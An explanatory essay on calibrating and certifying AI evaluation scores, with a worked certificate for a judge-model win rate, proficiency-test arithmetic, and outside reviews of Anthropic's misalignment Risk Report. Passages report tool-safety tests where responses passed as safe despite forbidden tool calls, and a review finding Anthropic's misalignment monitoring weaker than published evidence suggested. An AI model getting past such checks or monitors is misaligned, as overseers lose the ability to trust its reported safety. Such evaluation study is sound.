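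Masters and colleagues propose rollout cards as a remedy. A rollout is the record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's actions, the results and any failures. The card packages these records with the exact rule used to score them and a list of what that rule leaves out. Others can then apply a different rule without running the agent again. When Masters and colleagues did this with published outputs, scores changed by up to 20.9 points. In one set of tool-safety tests, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe under the original scoring contained forbidden tool calls.

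Conferences have relied on checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, asks authors whether they give enough detail to reproduce the main results, whether they report error bars and what these cover, and whether they include the instructions for any paid raters. Authors may answer no if they explain why. These checklists seem to have had limited effect, since most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked uncertainty estimates. They also don't cover company release notes, which can be published without going through a conference.

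*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed rules on judge models. The network is made up of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The guide says evaluators should check a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, keep its logs, and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. It does not cover the interpretation of results or "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most alignment scores come from propensity evaluations, so developers can apply the guide to them only by analogy.

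The table compares four of these proposals with NIST's six elements of a traceability claim. Its information on the AI 800-2 draft comes from NIST's announcement and the Princeton comment.

| Element | AI 800-2 draft | The network's guide | Rollout cards | NeurIPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined property | Evaluation objectives | Precise operational definition | Task and scoring rule | Claims must match results |
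| Measuring system | Protocol settings | Versions, provider, settings and judge logs | Full records and scoring rule | Code, data and settings |
| Result with uncertainty | Variation from answers and items | Standard errors or intervals | Others can calculate it from the records | Error bars |
| Reference at the time of comparison | None mentioned | Human judgements on a sample | Not covered | Instructions for paid raters |
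| Checks on the measuring system | Debugging and tracking of results | Trial runs and checks for degraded service | Record of failures | Not covered |
| Checks on the reference | None mentioned | Inspection of test items where possible | Not covered | Not covered |

These rules, written mainly for machine-learning evaluations, cover procedure and sampling error far better than the reference. The network's guide comes closest to a calibration, but it stops after one link of the traceability chain. An evaluator can follow it without stating the uncertainty of the human labels, who provided them, or when. The guide does recommend version numbers so that results "can always be traced back to the exact version" of an evaluation, but these only document a score's history.

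*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state when a dataset was created and whether its correct answers vary over time or between regions. It also asks for the judge's prompt and version, or the instructions for human raters. Neither this post nor the network's guide asks for an expiry date or the calibrations behind the human labels.

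### A certificate for a win rate

NIST has begun work on documentation templates, with a July 2026 draft titled *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). A certificate for an alignment score could be much narrower and fit on one page. In the invented example below, a developer compares a new policy, N-3, with an older one, O-2. The judge prefers N-3's response on 65% of prompts, the number that would normally appear in a release note.

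| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurand | The share of choices in which adult English speakers in Kenya, asked which response is more helpful, pick N-3's over O-2's. Ties not allowed. Prompts from the population sampled in set P-4. |
| Policies | N-3 and O-2, with checksums of their weights; temperature 0.7; one response per prompt |
| Instrument | Judge J-20B, with a checksum of its weights; prompt template 4; temperature 0; random order of responses. The developer did not use this judge in training. |
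| Reference | Choices by 400 adults under survey protocol W-1, 2–13 November 2026. Standard uncertainty from recruitment: 3.0 points, based on a comparison of three survey firms. |
| Calibration data | A random 400 of the 2,000 prompts, with one adult per prompt. People chose N-3 on 58% and the judge on 64%; they agreed on 80% of pairs. Correction: −6 points. |
| Judge's verdicts | N-3 preferred on 65% of 2,000 prompts. Three unreadable verdicts, counted as losses. |
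| Result | **59% ± 8 points (k = 2)** |
| Uncertainty budget | Sampling of prompts and people, 2.3 points; recruitment, 3.0 points; combined, 3.8 points |
| Checks | Judge: same verdict on 199 of 200 stored pairs before and after scoring. Survey: a second sample of adults chose N-3 on 57% of 200 repeated pairs. |
| Range of validity | These two policies and settings; single English prompts of under 1,000 words; test conditions only |
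| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or as soon as the developer changes either policy |

The correction is the prediction-powered inference described earlier. Without it, the developer would probably have reported 65% ± 2 points, with the ± 2 covering only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The corrected interval runs from 51% to 67%, so N-3 is probably better than O-2, but perhaps only slightly.

A report that gave only the win rate would not show where its uncertainty comes from or how to reduce it. Here, the judge reduces the sampling uncertainty only slightly, from 2.5 points with the 400 human choices alone to 2.3. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from recruitment, so the developer would gain most from finding out why the survey firms differ.

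The expiry date is the hardest entry to justify. Certificates for reference materials include one, but ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, bars laboratories from recommending a recalibration interval on a calibration certificate unless the customer has agreed. An instrument's drift depends partly on how its owner treats it. Stored model weights stay the same, but people's opinions and the prompts they write change over time. The six-month period is a guess, which the developer could test by repeating the survey.

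The certificate traces the win rate only as far as a survey. That is enough only if the people who rely on the score accept protocol W-1 as a reference.

### Cost, secrecy and fast-changing models

The labels for this certificate would not cost much. Even at $5 per judgement, 100 times what Liu and colleagues paid, 400 judgements would cost $2,000. Comparing three survey firms costs more, but one comparison can support many certificates. Keeping the records also costs little compared with rerunning an evaluation, since Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of evaluating leading models has risen 3- to 18-fold each year.

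Cost is a more serious objection for small outside evaluators. The network acknowledges that they may have to prioritise but doesn't say which steps matter most. ISED suggests making disclosure proportionate to a system's possible impact and risk. A developer comparing two drafts of a prompt for internal use doesn't need a certificate, but one that advertises a win rate to customers or regulators has less excuse for not having one. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), insurers and credentialing bodies increasingly use evaluation results. The comment asks NIST to address evaluation for certification and to treat behavioural safety as a separate domain.

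Publishing test prompts can contaminate later training data, and publishing successful jailbreaks can help attackers. ISED addresses this with different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the system's developer. The public might learn how an evaluator built and validated a dataset without seeing its contents. A rollout card can similarly list what its publisher left out and why. The certificate above contains no prompts or responses, so a developer could publish it without revealing any. But a reader who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the 400 adults ever existed, so an outside checker is more necessary when the data are secret.

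Models also change quickly. According to NIST's updates, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. If the survey and analysis take three weeks from a model's release, the certificate covers just under two-thirds of the model's time as the company's newest. A developer can reuse the survey protocol, the prompts and the comparison of firms for the next model, but not the 400 choices, because they concern the old model's responses. It could also reuse the judge's correction without new labels, but it would then have no evidence that the same correction applies to the new model.

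Developers may also fill in the boxes without improving the measurement, and ISED warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming. The certificate offers some protection because it contains a claim that can turn out to be wrong. If a second firm follows protocol W-1 and finds that people choose N-3 only 45% of the time, something in the budget is missing or too small. By contrast, a statement such as "we validated the judge against human raters" is compatible with almost any result. The certificate protects against gaming only if somebody occasionally repeats the survey.

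### How laboratories check one another

In physical measurement, accreditation bodies do some of this checking. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to have competent staff, validated methods, traceable results and evaluated uncertainties, and to manage threats to its impartiality. A national accreditation body periodically sends assessors, including experts in the technique, who watch the staff work and follow the records from selected past reports back to the calibration certificates.

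Accreditation covers only a listed set of tests. A laboratory accredited to measure tin in canned food cannot claim accreditation for mercury in fish. A company's in-house laboratory can qualify, so a developer could in principle seek accreditation for "win rate under protocol W-1". The lack of an SI unit would not rule this out. When traceability to the SI isn't technically possible, the standard allows other references, including clearly described methods or consensus standards accepted as fit for the purpose. No accreditation body appears to offer this for alignment scores yet, and a body that wanted to would first need assessors who understand both surveys and language models.

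Assessors can find bad procedures, but a laboratory can follow good procedures and still get a wrong answer. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore also requires laboratories to compare their results with others' where possible. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item to every laboratory and compares each result with an assigned value. A common score is

E = (laboratory's value − assigned value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

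where the two U's are expanded uncertainties. A result passes if E lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose an organiser establishes with a large survey that the win rate of N-3 over O-2 is 57% ± 4 points. Three laboratories measure it with judges:

| Laboratory | Result | E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, uncorrected judge | 65% ± 2 points | 1.8 | Fails |
| B, corrected judge | 59% ± 8 points | 0.2 | Passes |
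| C, uncorrected judge | 65% ± 15 points | 0.5 | Passes |

Laboratories A and C report the same win rate, but only A fails, because it claimed far more certainty than it had. C passes even though its result is nearly useless. To catch results like C's, organisers often use a second score that divides the error by a fixed spread, such as 3 points, whatever uncertainty the laboratory claims. A and C both score 2.7, which is above the usual warning level of 2 but below the failure level of 3.

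The organiser also has to decide whether to send every laboratory the same recorded responses, which tests only the scoring, or to give each one access to the policy, which also tests how the laboratory writes prompts and chooses settings. Results would probably differ more in the second case, which is closer to what an outsider does when trying to repeat a published score.

### Joint tests and sequestered data

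The nearest equivalent in AI is joint testing by the international network. In its first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, hallucinations and multilingual tasks. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. A judge model and human annotators rated the responses. The strength of the models' safeguards varied between languages, as did the judge's reliability compared with human review.

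These exercises produced lessons about method, including that annotators needed clearer guidelines. But they were not proficiency tests, because the institutes had no assigned value to compare their results with. When two institutes disagreed, they could tell that at least one had a problem, but not which. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network has since moved on to shared guidance, which it completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

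NIST is trying a different arrangement, in which it tests outside models itself on sequestered data. It launched the programme, AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary scheme that will grow over four phases, starting with a small number of models. NIST has cautioned against reading too much into the early version's results because it has few datasets and tasks. It doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

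Using a single tester removes differences between laboratories but does not validate the tester. If NIST's scoring code had a fault like those in the *Rollout Cards* audit, the fault would affect every model's score, and outsiders would have trouble finding it. None of the first three fields concerns alignment.

National metrology institutes have contributed mostly methods. NIST published the statistical guidance in AI 800-3, and the UK's institute produced the review by Adel and colleagues. France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, is part of INESIA, France's member of the international network, so its measurement specialists have a direct role in AI evaluation. No metrology institute appears to sell a calibration service for judge models or a certified set of preference labels.

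Such a service may not be a priority in the United States. The mandate of NIST's AI centre, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guidelines and help with voluntary standards, but its evaluations concentrate on demonstrable national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Scoring harmlessness or helpfulness falls largely outside that work.

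### Reviewers with inside access

When the evidence is confidential, only someone the developer gives access to can check it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The report draws on alignment assessments and the performance of automated monitors. It includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this review is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

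METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

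The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not repeat any measurements. Readers also have to take into account that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says that METR's changes in response to Anthropic's comments did not alter the review's conclusions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), had better terms. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.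 This arrangement would also suit a confidential calibration, because readers would at least know when part of the chain was hidden.

Both reviews resemble an accreditation assessment more than a comparison between laboratories. The reviewers examined Anthropic's evidence and reasoning but did not produce a second value to compare with the first. For a win rate, a reviewer with access could do both by inspecting the survey records and then commissioning a few hundred new judgements.

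More companies may soon have outside checkers. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

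An audit of internal controls might establish that a company ran its evaluations, kept the logs and followed its own rules for releasing a model, but not necessarily that a 65% win rate was correct. To check the win rate, the standards would have to give auditors access to the calibration data and require them to repeat some of the measurements.

The auditors would also have to disclose more about themselves than evaluators usually do. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every audit report describe the auditors, the scope, the methods, the access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports it examined left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Since the companies will hire the auditors, readers will particularly need to know who can dismiss them and who decides what they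 may publish.
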